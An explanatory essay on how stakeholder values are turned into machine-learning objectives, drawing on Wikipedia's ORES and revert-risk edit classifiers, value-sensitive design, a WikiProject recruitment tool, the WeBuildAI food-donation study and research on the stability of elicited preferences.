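# Translating stakeholder values into machine-learning objectives

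## What does it mean to turn a value into an optimisation target?

Online platforms use machine learning to sort what people contribute. A classifier may flag vandalism in an encyclopaedia or abuse in a comment section, and a ranking system may determine which posts a reader sees first. The people who run and use these platforms describe what they want in ordinary words, such as good content, motivated contributors or fair treatment, but a machine-learning system can only optimise a quantity. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers to make that quantity, called the optimisation target or objective, as large or as small as the training procedure can, often within constraints. Turning a value into an optimisation target means choosing a quantity to represent it. This choice takes several steps, and some of the value's meaning can be lost at any of them. The process is unusually easy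 to observe on Wikipedia, because its volunteers and engineers argue about their models in public.

### One edit and the terms of classification

Suppose a first-time Wikipedia editor correctly adds to the article on her home town that the old bridge has reopened. She cites no source, misspells the river's name and deletes a bracket, which breaks the table at the top of the page. A patroller, a volunteer who checks recent changes, can revert (undo) the edit, or fix the table and leave her a note about sources. Anyone who builds a classifier to help patrollers has to decide what it should report about edits like hers.

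A stakeholder is anyone who uses a system or is affected by its decisions, including people who never see it. The patroller wants a manageable queue. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020) reports about 142,000 edits a day on English Wikipedia, all of which go live before anyone reviews them. Readers want a page that works. The newcomer, who has probably never heard of a classifier, wants the fact she added to stay, or at least a civil reply. These wants are values under the definition that *Keeping Community in the Loop* (Smith, Yu and colleagues, 2020) adopts for its interviews with Wikipedians: "what a person or group of people consider important in life".

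The classifier has the narrower job of scoring edits. It learns from past edits with labels such as "damaging" or "not damaging", then gives each new edit a score between 0 and 1, which engineers usually read as the probability of damage. The Signpost (2015), Wikipedia's community newspaper, printed sample scores for two edits, 0.834 and 0.049, when it announced the scoring service that later became standard on Wikipedia.

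Training also needs a loss function, which measures how wrong a score is. A common choice is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the label on the edit with the score of 0.834 is "damaging", the loss is −ln 0.834, or about 0.18. If the label is "not damaging", the loss is −ln 0.166, or about 1.80, which is about ten times as much. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples. The newcomer's feelings about a revert don't affect this average unless somebody has found a way to put them into the labels or the loss.

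A score has no effect until someone picks a threshold above which the system acts, for example by flagging the edit for review. The classifier can then produce a false positive, by marking an acceptable edit as bad, or a false negative, by letting a bad edit through. A flag on the newcomer's edit is correct if the people who supplied the labels took "damaging" to cover broken tables, but it is a false positive if they took the word to mean vandalism.

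Some invented figures for 1,000 edits show how the usual measures fit together. Engineers call a table of this kind a confusion matrix.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Acceptable | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of edits that are damaging, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Recall, the share of damaging edits that the classifier flags, is 60 in 100, or 60%. The false positive rate, the share of acceptable edits that it flags, is 90 in 900, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged edits that are damaging, is 60 in 150, or 40%. Readers depend mostly on recall. As Smith and colleagues point out, reviewers care about precision because they spend time on false alarms when it is low, while a high false positive rate affects the people who make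 good edits.

The classifier's accuracy, the share of all edits it gets right, is 87% here. A program that never flagged anything would be useless but would score 90%, so choosing a measure is already a choice about values.

The base rate matters more than beginners tend to expect. Precision follows from the other three figures:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

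With the same recall and false positive rate but a base rate of 2%, precision falls from 40% to about 11%. Real cases can be more extreme. In late 2025, engineers at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, looked for the threshold at which a model would flag 15% of unreverted edits in each of many language editions. They posted the results in *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. On Thai Wikipedia, where editors had reverted about 6% of the edits in the sample, the results work out at 86% recall and 27% precision. On Urdu Wikipedia, where they had reverted about 0.2%, the results work out at 80% recall and about 1% precision, so a patroller would open roughly a hundred flagged edits to find one that somebody had reverted.

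Part of that gap may come from the measure itself, because an edit can survive either because it is good or because nobody checked it. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WE 1.3.4 Roll out Revert Risk Filters to Wikis* lists Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia with 26 active editors and more than 109,000 non-bot edits in a month. When so few editors are available to check so many edits, the fact that an edit wasn't reverted is weak evidence that it is good.

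### The chain of translation

Between "we want good articles and we want newcomers to stay" and a flag on a particular edit lie eight links.

1. Value. Someone decides whose concerns the system should serve, and which of those concerns.
2. Working definition. The designers say what the value means in this setting. "Good content" could mean edits that leave an article better than before or edits that break no rule, and the newcomer's edit might pass on the first reading and fail on the second.
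3. Measurable proxy. Wikipedia's servers keep no record of whether an edit improved an article. The designers therefore pick something observable to stand in for improvement, such as whether another editor reverted the edit.
4. Labels. The designers choose who or what supplies the answer for each training example, and how to word the question if people supply it.
5. Loss function. The designers choose how heavily each kind of mistake counts in training. If errors on acceptable edits count five times as much as errors on damaging ones, the trained model will give high scores more sparingly.
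6. Threshold. Someone chooses the score at which the system acts, and with it the balance between missed damage and false alarms.
7. Evaluation metric. The team chooses the figure by which it will call the model good, and the edits on which to compute it. An average over all edits can hide a poor result for newcomers.
8. Action in the world. Someone decides what a high score sets off. A coloured mark in a patroller's list and an automatic revert can follow from the same score, and the newcomer experiences them very differently.

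Optimisation happens more than once in this chain. Training minimises the loss. The threshold search on the Thai and Urdu editions was a smaller optimisation that maximised the number of reverted edits caught while flagging no more than 15% of the others. A full objective includes both the quantity being optimised and the limit.

The numbering gives the logical order, but practitioners often follow a different one. Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, observe that practitioners typically choose a generic model, such as binary classification, because it resembles their problem, and then fit it using a metric such as accuracy. They may even start with the model and then ask how it might apply to their goals. A team that starts with binary classification has committed to a yes-or-no answer before asking whether "damaging" is a matter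 of degree.

Later steps in the chain cannot restore information that an earlier step has dropped. If the labels do not separate clumsiness from malice, no threshold will separate them either, although a gentle action at the end can soften the result. It is also easy to mistake a proxy for the thing it stands for. In the example that The Signpost printed in 2015, the web address requests a model named "reverted", but the result comes back under the name "damaging". This may be only a slip in a draft interface, but "reverted" describes what another editor did to the newcomer's edit, whereas "damaging" is a judgment of the edit itself.

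### ORES and the models that followed it

The service in that announcement was ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, which went online in July 2015. Aaron Halfaker, then a research scientist at the Wikimedia Foundation, led the work and built most of the models. He had earlier helped to diagnose why Wikipedia was losing editors. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence Aims to Make Wikipedia Friendlier and Better* (2015) reports that research traced the loss to the site's bureaucracy and to hard-line responses to newcomers' mistakes, and that semi-automated tools for undoing edits had made such responses easy. Halfaker wanted to improve those tools.

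His design scored each edit on two measures, where earlier tools had mostly used one. The "damaging" model estimates whether the edit harms the article, and the "goodfaith" model estimates whether its author meant well. An edit that is damaging and in bad faith is vandalism. The newcomer's edit should be scored as damaging but in good faith, and a tool that shows both scores lets the patroller treat her differently from a vandal. According to an archived Wikimedia page on the service, its purpose is to find good-faith contributors who may be causing damage inadvertently and to offer them support.

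ORES returned scores to any program that requested them but did not edit articles itself. Volunteer developers and the foundation's product teams decided how to use the scores. Smith and colleagues list the tools that used them, which include bots, browser add-ons, stand-alone programs such as Huggle (which finds and reverts vandalism), and the foundation's own features for patrolling edits and new pages. By 2020 ORES had 110 classifiers, including some for article quality or topic. Halfaker and Geiger explain that they deliberately avoided a single gold standard of quality and instead let volunteers assemble labels, commission a model and use its scores as they liked.

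In a notice on the project's code page, Wikimedia says it retired the ORES infrastructure in late 2023 and replaced it with a newer system, Lift Wing. Some of the old models still run on Lift Wing without new training, and Wikimedia warns that the quality of their predictions may drift. The foundation's machine-learning team focused on revert risk models, which predict whether someone will revert an edit. A team member explained on the Wikimedia mailing list that, after years of work, building one model per wiki had reached about 33 of 330 wikis, whereas a language-agnostic model could serve all of them.

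The revert risk models have only partly replaced the older "damaging" and "goodfaith" models. The Wikimedia Phabricator task *Help migrate WikiLoop* presents the new models as a more precise and better-performing replacement. Another Phabricator task, *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*, describes them as a complement to the older pair and a way to reach wikis that never had it. Deployment has followed the second description. Engineers switched on the new filter for Thai Wikipedia in December 2025, with a threshold of 0.708, according to the Phabricator task *Enable revertrisk filters in thwiki*. A plan to bring it to more than 150 other Wikipedias without the older models was still open in March 2026. By August 2026, three revert risk models were in production, one language-agnostic, one multilingual and one for the database Wikidata, according to the Phabricator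 task *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*.

People disagree about whether the new models are better, at least for English. A critic on the Wikimedia mailing list reported preliminary results in which the revert risk model did significantly worse than the older pair of models for patrolling English Wikipedia. Someone replied that people who had moved their bots over were happy and that nobody had asked to switch back. The bot operators' satisfaction is weak evidence about accuracy, and the preliminary results are not much stronger.

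For the newcomer, the change in what the model predicts matters more than its accuracy. Wikimedia's *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, the draft model card that publicly describes the model, says it is meant to detect edits that others might revert, whether or not the editor acted in good faith. On a wiki that has only the revert risk filter, the newcomer and the vandal can therefore receive the same score for different reasons, and a patroller must read the edits to tell them apart.

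### Values, norms and design requirements

In 2013 the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel proposed that engineers draw up a values hierarchy, which covers the upper links of the chain. Delft Design for Values (2018), an institute in the Netherlands, describes it as a systematic way to make values specific. The hierarchy has general values at the top, norms about what people should do or avoid in the middle, and design requirements concrete enough to build to at the bottom. In one of van de Poel's examples, on chicken housing, concern for the animals' welfare leads to a norm that hens should have enough room, which in turn leads to a minimum floor area per hen.

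In his slides at KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel distinguishes conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general, from specification, which makes it definite enough to guide decisions in a particular context. Designers easily confuse the two, but only specification requires knowledge of the domain. A philosopher can conceptualise a value without knowing anything about hens or encyclopaedias. Each level of the hierarchy specifies the one above, and the level above shows what each requirement is for. A requirement that serves no norm on the level above does not belong in the design.

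Moving down the hierarchy from value to norm to requirement always takes judgment, not just deduction. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farm technology, illustrates this with the value of autonomy. One norm under autonomy is to refrain from steering users' decisions. The guide derives requirements from such norms, for example that the system always reveal the available options and show their pros and cons. Another team could accept the same norms and write different requirements. The hierarchy records these judgments so that people can see where they disagree.

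Wikipedia already has a norm for the newcomer's case, the policy "don't bite the newcomers". One designer could turn it into a requirement that every patrolling tool show a good-faith score beside the damage score. Another could require that the false positive rate for people in their first week stay below some limit. Both requirements respond to the norm, but a tool could meet either one and fail the other.

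For a hen house, the translation is more or less finished at this point, because an inspector can check the floor area with a tape measure. Good faith can't be measured that way, so a requirement that mentions it still needs a proxy, labels, a loss function and a threshold, and choosing each one takes a judgment as open as the earlier ones. The values hierarchy covers roughly the first two steps of the whole translation.

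### Four reflexive values

JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves, whose argument Fish and Stark take up, raise a deeper objection to the top-down picture itself. They criticise design methods that first identify a value and then apply it, as though its meaning were complete before the work began. They would treat a value as a hypothesis that designers use to examine a situation and may revise in light of what they find. On this view, nobody knows quite what "don't bite the newcomers" requires of a classifier until people have used one for a while. The disagreement with van de Poel seems smaller than it sounds, since his hierarchy doesn't deduce requirements from values and so leaves room for revision. But a chart with values at the top and requirements at the bottom encourages people to fill it in once and not revisit it.

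If no formula leads from a value to a model, designers need some other way to judge the result. Fish and Stark propose four "reflexive values" as goals for the modelling process itself.

Value fidelity is how well a model's mechanisms represent a value as people actually practise it. Fish and Stark conclude that designers should restrict a model to the social setting they made it for, because a concept such as fairness is specific to its context and transfers poorly to others. The revert risk models are a hard case for this advice. A single language-agnostic model for hundreds of communities is close to what Fish and Stark warn against, yet the foundation built it for the sake of fairness, because communities without their own models were getting nothing. Setting a separate threshold for each wiki restores a little of the local fit but does not change what the score means.

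Appropriate accuracy covers the data, the proxies and the meanings that modellers attach to their variables, as well as the error rates in a confusion matrix. A model could predict reverts perfectly and still be inaccurate in this sense if its makers presented its output as predictions of damage. Fish and Stark add that a simple model that people can explain will probably serve normative goals better than a more elaborate one. This presumption is reasonable but would need checking case by case.

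Value legibility fails when a model does not represent effects that people know matter. For example, a newcomer may give up after her edit is reverted, but neither the labels nor the loss includes her departure. Fish and Stark let designers either add this effect to the model or address it in another way, such as through the wording of the message she receives, but not ignore it.

Reasonable people disagree about values, and modellers take a side whether they intend to or not. Unexamined assumptions slip in most easily through proxies, because after a while people treat the proxy as the truth. The design of ORES handled this comparatively well, because Halfaker and Geiger wanted several classifiers that might contradict one another, and a public process in which volunteers would train, audit and dispute them.

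None of the four yields a number, and a team could claim to satisfy all of them. They work better as questions from outsiders than as a checklist that designers complete about themselves, so it matters who the outsiders are. Contesting a model takes time, technical confidence and knowing that the model exists. The woman who broke the table has none of these, and Smith and colleagues found newcomers like her especially hard to recruit even for an interview.

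## How do designers find out what stakeholders value?

Designers can talk to people and interpret what they hear, or they can collect people's choices between concrete cases and fit a mathematical model to them. Talking is the older approach, and its best-known form is value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed for technology in general. Its practitioners move repeatedly between three kinds of work. In conceptual work, they ask which values are at stake and for whom. In empirical work, they study how people in the setting think and behave. In technical work, they examine how particular features of the technology help or hinder those values.

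Friedman and her co-author Peter Kahn also drew up a list of twelve values they considered universal, including privacy, autonomy and calmness. Such lists remain popular. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, took their values from published documents on AI ethics. They broke each value down into criteria and then into things a person can check, such as counts of false positives. They also arranged the values in a circle, with those likely to conflict, such as privacy and explainability, opposite each other. A team can use a list to remind itself where to look, but it would have to ask Wikipedia's volunteers to learn that they dislike automated invitations.

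Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, adapted Friedman's approach to algorithms. In the usual practice, they argue, a team starts by fixing a prediction target and then trains on historical data, so stakeholders can react only after the team has made the most important choice. Their method has five steps:

1. Identify the stakeholders and study what they want.
2. Choose algorithms that fit, and build prototypes.
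3. Work out with the community how to test them.
4. Deploy the prototypes, collect feedback and revise.
5. Evaluate the result for acceptance, accuracy and impact.

Acceptance means that the tool is compatible with stakeholders' values, accuracy means that it solves their problem, and impact covers what happens to the community afterwards. Ordinary error rates are relevant only to accuracy.

### Recruiting for WikiProjects

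Zhu and colleagues tried the method on WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who look after Wikipedia's articles on one topic, such as medicine or military history. There had once been about 2,157 projects, but by July 2017 only 506 were active, and only 12% of those had more than ten active members. The researchers wanted to build a tool that would suggest new recruits.

The researchers identified three stakeholders: newcomers, project organisers and Wikipedia as a whole. They relied on earlier research for newcomers and Wikipedia. Nobody had studied the organisers, so the researchers posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 active projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. Organisers tended to want people with some experience, whereas Wikipedia's larger problem was the loss of beginners. Some organisers also judged a recruit's fit by topic alone, although an analysis of 15 years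 of data had found that newcomers with personal ties to a project's members do well too. Organisers also wanted to send the invitations themselves, and one wrote that the point was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm".

The researchers used three rules to turn these answers into a design. They dropped any option to which some stakeholders strongly objected, such as full automation. They favoured options that some people liked and nobody strongly opposed. Where preferences differed, they built several versions and ran them side by side.

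| What people wanted | What the tool did |
|---|---|
| Recruits who are still active | Considered only editors with at least five edits in the past month |
| Experienced recruits (organisers) and beginners who stay (Wikipedia) | Ranked editors with 5–99 edits and editors with 100–999 edits separately |
| Interest in the topic | Ranked editors by recent edits to the project's articles, and by the similarity between their past topics and the project's |
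| Ties to current members (earlier research) | Ranked editors by messages on members' discussion pages, and by overlap with the articles that members edit |
| No vandals (feedback on the first batch) | Removed editors with blocks, bans or warnings |
| Closer matches (a change after the second batch) | Required five recent edits on the project's articles instead of one |
| The final say for organisers | Listed candidates with reasons, and left the invitation to the organiser |

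The overlap measure is an example of turning a loose notion into arithmetic. It divides the number of articles that both editors have edited by the product of the square roots of their totals. If one has edited 25 articles, the other 100, and 10 of these are the same, the score is 10 ÷ (5 × 10), or 0.2.

Every row of the table required a judgement that the survey had not settled. The researchers defined "experienced" as 100 edits because the Wikimedia Foundation used that threshold, although one organiser had asked for a couple of hundred edits in the project's own subject. Filtering on warnings seems natural for a recruitment tool, but ORES leaves warnings out of its scores on principle. Explanations also mattered. Organisers found the reasoning behind two of the four rankings confusing, and the researchers temporarily withdrew both, even though one of them, the ranking by messages to members,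 was supported by good research.

### What the invitations achieved

The tool made 385 recommendations in four batches over six months. Of the 26 organisers who signed up, 16 used it actively, on behalf of 18 projects. They sent 100 invitations and commented favourably on the tool. The simplest ranking, by recent edits to the project's articles, did best. Its average rating was 3.24 out of 5, and organisers invited 47% of its candidates. The other three rankings had average ratings between 2.33 and 2.76 and invitation rates between 16% and 28%.

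In the survey, organisers said they preferred experienced candidates, but they rated experienced and inexperienced candidates almost equally (2.85 and 2.88) and invited similar shares of each (34% and 32%). The tool may have already selected the more promising beginners. Either way, a designer who took the survey literally and filtered out beginners would have built in a preference that organisers barely acted on.

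To measure impact, the researchers compared each editor's edits to the project's articles in the week before and the week after. Activity fell in every group, as it usually does among newcomers. Experienced newcomers who matched a project but received no message kept 38% of their earlier activity, while those an organiser invited kept 81%. The difference is 43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 74), not a 43% increase as Zhu and colleagues describe it, since activity declined in both groups. The invited editors did not edit less elsewhere on Wikipedia. For inexperienced newcomers, the invitation made no detectable difference (18% without, 19% with).

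The design cannot prove that the invitations caused the gap, because organisers chose whom to invite and may have picked keener editors. The published figures allow a rough check. If organisers had only picked editors who were already keen, invited and uninvited candidates together should have kept about as much activity as the group that received nothing, which kept 38%. The uninvited candidates kept about 33%, and organisers invited between a quarter and a third of all candidates, which puts the combined figure between 45% and 50%. This is only weak evidence of a real effect, because the margins of error are wide and the candidates whom organisers saw may have been better matches to begin with.

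The researchers also picked other suitable editors at random and sent them a standard invitation or a thank-you note. Neither had a detectable effect, so a message alone is probably not enough. The organiser's choice of whom to invite, reputation, personal wording or later support may have made the difference. Zhu and colleagues propose an experiment to separate these explanations. Organisers would name everyone they wanted to invite, and the researchers would then control who got a personal invitation, a standard one or nothing.

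One beginner wrote back that they could not find the project page. The researchers think that such editors still had too much to learn to use an invitation. They had surveyed organisers but relied on published work for the newcomers' needs, and a few conversations with beginners might have revealed this earlier.

### Interviews about ORES

Smith and colleagues applied the same approach to ORES, a system already in wide use. They interviewed 16 people by phone or video: Halfaker, an intern who had helped build the system, three other foundation employees, two outside researchers, two volunteer developers and seven editors. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories from the transcripts instead of testing a hypothesis. They labelled passages, grouped the labels into themes and kept recruiting in each group until further interviews added nothing new. They then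 posted a draft on the Village Pump, Wikipedia's general discussion forum, and made small revisions in response to comments.

The interviews yielded five shared values.

1. Reduce the effort of maintaining the encyclopaedia, for instance by sorting the patrollers' queue.
2. Keep human judgement as the final authority. One developer would welcome an accurate bot as long as somebody could press a "stop" button.
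3. Support different people's ways of working. Some editors look for promising drafts, while others go straight to the worst edits. Huggle suits neither the patroller nor the newcomer who broke a table, because it has no button for fixing an edit that is nearly good.
4. Encourage positive engagement with diverse groups of editors. Newcomers should be able to tell when an algorithm reverted them, and how to reach a human who can reconsider.
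5. Establish the trustworthiness of people and algorithms. One editor wanted trusted colleagues to be able to report wrong flags, whether or not they understood the model.

Some stakeholder comments come close to specifying a technical setting. Wikipedia editors preferred high recall and accepted the extra false alarms because people check what ORES flags. One editor added that a fully automatic bot has to be more restrictive.

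Smith and colleagues were surprised to find no obvious conflict between the groups, which they had expected to want different things. The conflicts they found were between values. Fast reverts save effort but can discourage newcomers. Using editors' past warnings would shorten the patrollers' queue, but Halfaker rejected it on ethical grounds. The freedom to experiment with the scores let one volunteer build a bot that reverted many good edits. Halfaker also worried that control over the system would stay with a few people like himself. If the conflicts are between values, giving each group a fair share of votes would not resolve them, because the same patroller wants both a shorter queue and a kinder welcome for newcomers.

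The finding that the groups did not conflict is weaker, though. The study included only two developers and two outside researchers, which is too few to show where developers and researchers disagree. The one editor whom Smith and colleagues describe as a newcomer had made about 300 edits, so he had evidently stayed. The study included nobody who had left after a revert, though the fourth value concerns these people most, and nobody who only reads Wikipedia.

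Another difficulty is that Halfaker was both a participant and an author, and also put the team in touch with foundation staff, developers and researchers. His co-authors kept him out of the analysis and the writing of the results, and they are confident that the contributions would be similar without his interview. These precautions address the influence of his interview better than that of his introductions, since the people he introduced may have shared his outlook. The draft on the Village Pump provided a useful outside check, but mostly from the kind of editor who reads that page.

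Interviews also don't turn a value into a machine-learning objective. Smith and colleagues suggest that people might one day request a model by naming the errors they want to minimise. Their example of a request that protects newcomers asks for the fewest false negatives among newcomers, with an overall error below 0.1. But in the usual sense of "false negative", which they follow elsewhere, this request would select the model that lets the fewest bad newcomer edits through, and it could do so by flagging a great many good ones. This is presumably a slip, but it shows that even researchers who know exactly which value they mean can specify the wrong objective.

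### Models that vote

Alternatively, stakeholders can produce the model themselves. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, built such a system with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff matched donations to recipients by hand, more than 100 on a busy day, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to distribute donations more equally but did not know how much extra driving that was worth.

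Twenty-three participants took part, drawn from staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. In the first session each of them saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and a few other factors. From these choices the researchers estimated a list of weights for each person, one weight per factor. In the model, a recipient's worth to person *i* is

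worth = (weights of person *i*) · (the recipient's factors) + random noise

where the dot means that each factor is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. The fitting procedure looks for weights that make the person's actual choices likely, and the noise allows for some inconsistency.

In the second session, participants wrote their own scoring rule, giving points for each factor. Many then answered another 50 to 100 pairs to retrain the fitted model. In the third session, they compared their rule with the fitted model on 50 new pairs, without knowing which was which. Of the 15 people who finished, ten chose the fitted model and five their own rule. One director of a shelter and food pantry kept his rule although it predicted only 76% of his answers, against 90% for the fitted model. He thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case choices.

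For every incoming donation, each person's model ranks all possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With *m* recipients, the one in place *k* gets *m* − *k* points. If one model ranks three recipients a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then a gets 2 points, b gets 3 and c gets 1, so b comes first. Nearly all participants thought some groups should count for more, and their average weights were 46% for staff, 24% for recipients, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. A human dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final decision.

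Lee and colleagues tested the system on records of 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which is 0 when every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all, was 68 under the dispatchers and 42 under the algorithm. With the algorithm, the median poverty rate in the recipients' areas rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip shortened from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

The more even spread is weak evidence for participation. Dispatchers had produced the skew through habit and convenience, not policy, and choosing recipients at random brought the index down to 32. The more impressive result is that the algorithm sent more food to poor areas with slightly shorter trips. But the researchers compared it only with the dispatchers and with random selection, not with a rule the staff might have written by themselves, so nobody knows how much the other stakeholders improved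 the allocation. The results are also simulated, and real recipients and drivers can refuse.

The effects on the people involved are easier to attribute to the process. Participants said it made them trust the algorithm and the charity more, except for one volunteer, who trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. Staff learned that they had overestimated how much volunteers cared about travel time.

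Fitting models still required interviews. The factors in the models came from an earlier study of what stakeholders considered fair. Lee and colleagues kept the factors that people mentioned most and for which reliable data existed, so nobody could include a concern that had no data source. The people who eat the food did not build models. Staff of the recipient organisations represented them, partly because the charity had no contact details for them.

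### Do constructed choices express settled values?

Methods like this one assume that people have preferences for the researcher to find. Robertson and Salehi (2020) doubt this assumption in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*. They studied San Francisco's school assignment system, in which families rank schools and an algorithm follows the rankings as closely as the available places allow. Families formed their rankings under time pressure and on the advice of people like themselves, then defended them as the best reflection of their child's interests. A parents' council wanted better schools in its own neighbourhoods, which no ranking of existing schools can express. Robertson and Salehi still think preference elicitation can build trust where stakeholders have roughly equal power, citing the food-donation study.

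The food-donation study supports their doubt, because participants' answers depended partly on how they were asked. One volunteer favoured large organisations in some pairs and small ones in others, then decided while writing his rule that size should not matter. A staff member gave most weight to poverty and income when she wrote a rule, but to travel time when she chose from pairs, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations.

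Lee and colleagues reply that people don't need a settled view at the start, because the procedure helps them form one. Participants go back and forth between cases and rules until the two agree, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium, and then choose the model that represents them. This reply works for the volunteer but less well for the staff member, who ended with two defensible models, had to decide whether she was an idealist or a dispatcher, and chose the dispatcher's model. The fitted model's popularity may also partly reflect the order of the sessions, since many participants built it last.

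Newer studies have measured how stable such answers are. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, and six pairs came back twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had already questioned the assumption that answers are stable, based on studies with fewer than 50 participants each.

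Some of this is noise, which a fitted model can average out. People whose way of deciding changed are harder to model. Individual models made errors about 16 percentage points more often for participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for stable participants. Other people came to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they thought. A designer should trust their earlier answers in the first case and their later answers in the second, but can't tell from the choices alone which it was. These participants were laypeople judging invented patients, so the figures may not apply to people who know the work, as the food charity's participants did.

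Interviews give some idea of what stakeholders' choices leave out. When Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 people to explain their kidney-allocation decisions, ten described cut-offs or other non-linear uses of a factor, which a simple weighted sum misses. Four changed their opinions during the conversation. Six were unsure of some of their judgements, and a forced choice does not record that uncertainty.

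Flanigan and Si (2026) show in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that pairwise comparisons can miss some values even if everyone answers consistently. These values concern a decision rule as a whole. For example, whether a rule burdens one group disproportionately depends on all its decisions together, so a person who cares about proportionality has no definite answer when shown a single pair. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind do not affect the answers at all, so a researcher could not detect them. A Wikipedian who thinks patrolling tools should not flag newcomers' good edits more often than other people's could not express this by choosing which of two edits to flag, however many pairs she saw. The food-donation study partly avoided the problem by listing each recipient's recent donations among the factors, so every pair showed some of the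 wider pattern of donations.

Flanigan and Si would also let people report that they are torn or indifferent. In their simulations, these answers considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences. They also propose asking people to state their priorities directly, much as in the interviews this method was meant to replace, and interpreting their choices in that light. People would state these priorities both in their own words and through structured questions.

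## What is lost when quality becomes a label?

A design team can learn what people care about from interviews and pairwise choices, but a classifier learns only from the answers attached to its training examples. A team that wants a model of edit quality therefore has to pick a question that somebody can answer thousands of times. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas call this stage problem formulation. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), based on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, argues that the fairness of a project often depends as much on how the team formulates the problem as on any property of the finished model. Teams negotiate the formulation as they go and rarely treat it as a moral choice.

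Wikipedia's engineers formulated the same problem in two ways, which allows an unusually direct comparison. For ORES, they asked editors whether an edit was damaging and whether its author had meant well. For the revert risk models, they looked up whether anyone had reverted the edit.

### Asking editors

ORES offered both kinds of label from early on. Wikimedia's archived page on ORES lists a "basic" level of support, with models trained on reverts, and an "advanced" level, with models trained on editors' answers. The page warns that editors revert many edits for reasons other than damage, so the weakness of reverts as a label was already known when the foundation later built its new models on them.

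For the advanced level, volunteers used a tool called Wiki Labels to compare the text before and after each edit in a batch and answer the two questions. Halfaker and Geiger explain that the tool hid who had made each edit to reduce bias against certain kinds of editors.

Because the engineers had to write a form, they asked patrollers what "damaging" meant, and the answers led to the second question. Patrollers wanted to respond quite differently to vandalism and to honest mistakes that also made an article worse. Wikipedians already described such mistakes as "good faith", a term with a local meaning that outsiders would not fully share. A team that had simply downloaded its labels might never have had this conversation.

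Such labels take a lot of work to collect, because some models need tens of thousands of them and damage is rare. In the statistics Halfaker and Geiger report for one English model, 743 of 19,445 edits (3.8%) were damaging. At that rate, a volunteer reads about 26 edits to find one that is damaging.

The engineers saved labour by leaving out edits from people they trusted. Before the Albanian campaign, Halfaker asked for a list of trusted user groups so that "we don't waste people's time reviewing good work", according to the task on Wikimedia Phabricator. Of 19,998 sampled edits, the script passed 4,563 to volunteers, which would still take about 38 hours to review at half a minute each. For Persian Wikipedia, under the build instructions on Wikimedia Phabricator, users counted as trusted if they had made 1,000 edits or belonged to a group such as administrators. The shortcut is sensible,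 but it assumes that trusted users' edits aren't damaging, because volunteers can't label edits they never see.

The labeling form also caused mistakes. In 2017 an engineer found 203 English edits labeled both "not damaging" and "bad faith", a combination that, he wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator, "should be impossible". The form had yes/no buttons for both questions, but "yes" was the unfavorable answer to the first and the favorable answer to the second. According to a related Phabricator task, the software had also treated missing good-faith answers as "false". These two faults may not explain all 203 cases, because a vandal can improve a page by accident, as one Phabricator commenter half-seriously acknowledged.

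Even a well-designed form has limits. A volunteer who sees only the changed text will catch an insult or a broken table, but will miss a river's length being changed from 84 to 48 kilometres unless they check the source. Volunteers can only guess whether an edit was made in good faith, and hiding the editor's identity to reduce prejudice also removes useful evidence, such as earlier warnings. In the Albanian campaign, only one volunteer labelled each edit, so the data could not show where volunteers would have disagreed.

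Even if the newcomer's edit about the bridge were correctly labeled "damaging" and "good faith", the labels would not record that she added something true and useful.

### Learning from reverts

Reverts are very easy to collect because Wikipedia stores its editing history. In *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) used them to assemble training data in 47 languages, which would not have been feasible with volunteer labelling. A newer model for Wikidata, presented in *Wikidata vandalism detection with graph linguistic fusion*, is also trained to predict reverts.

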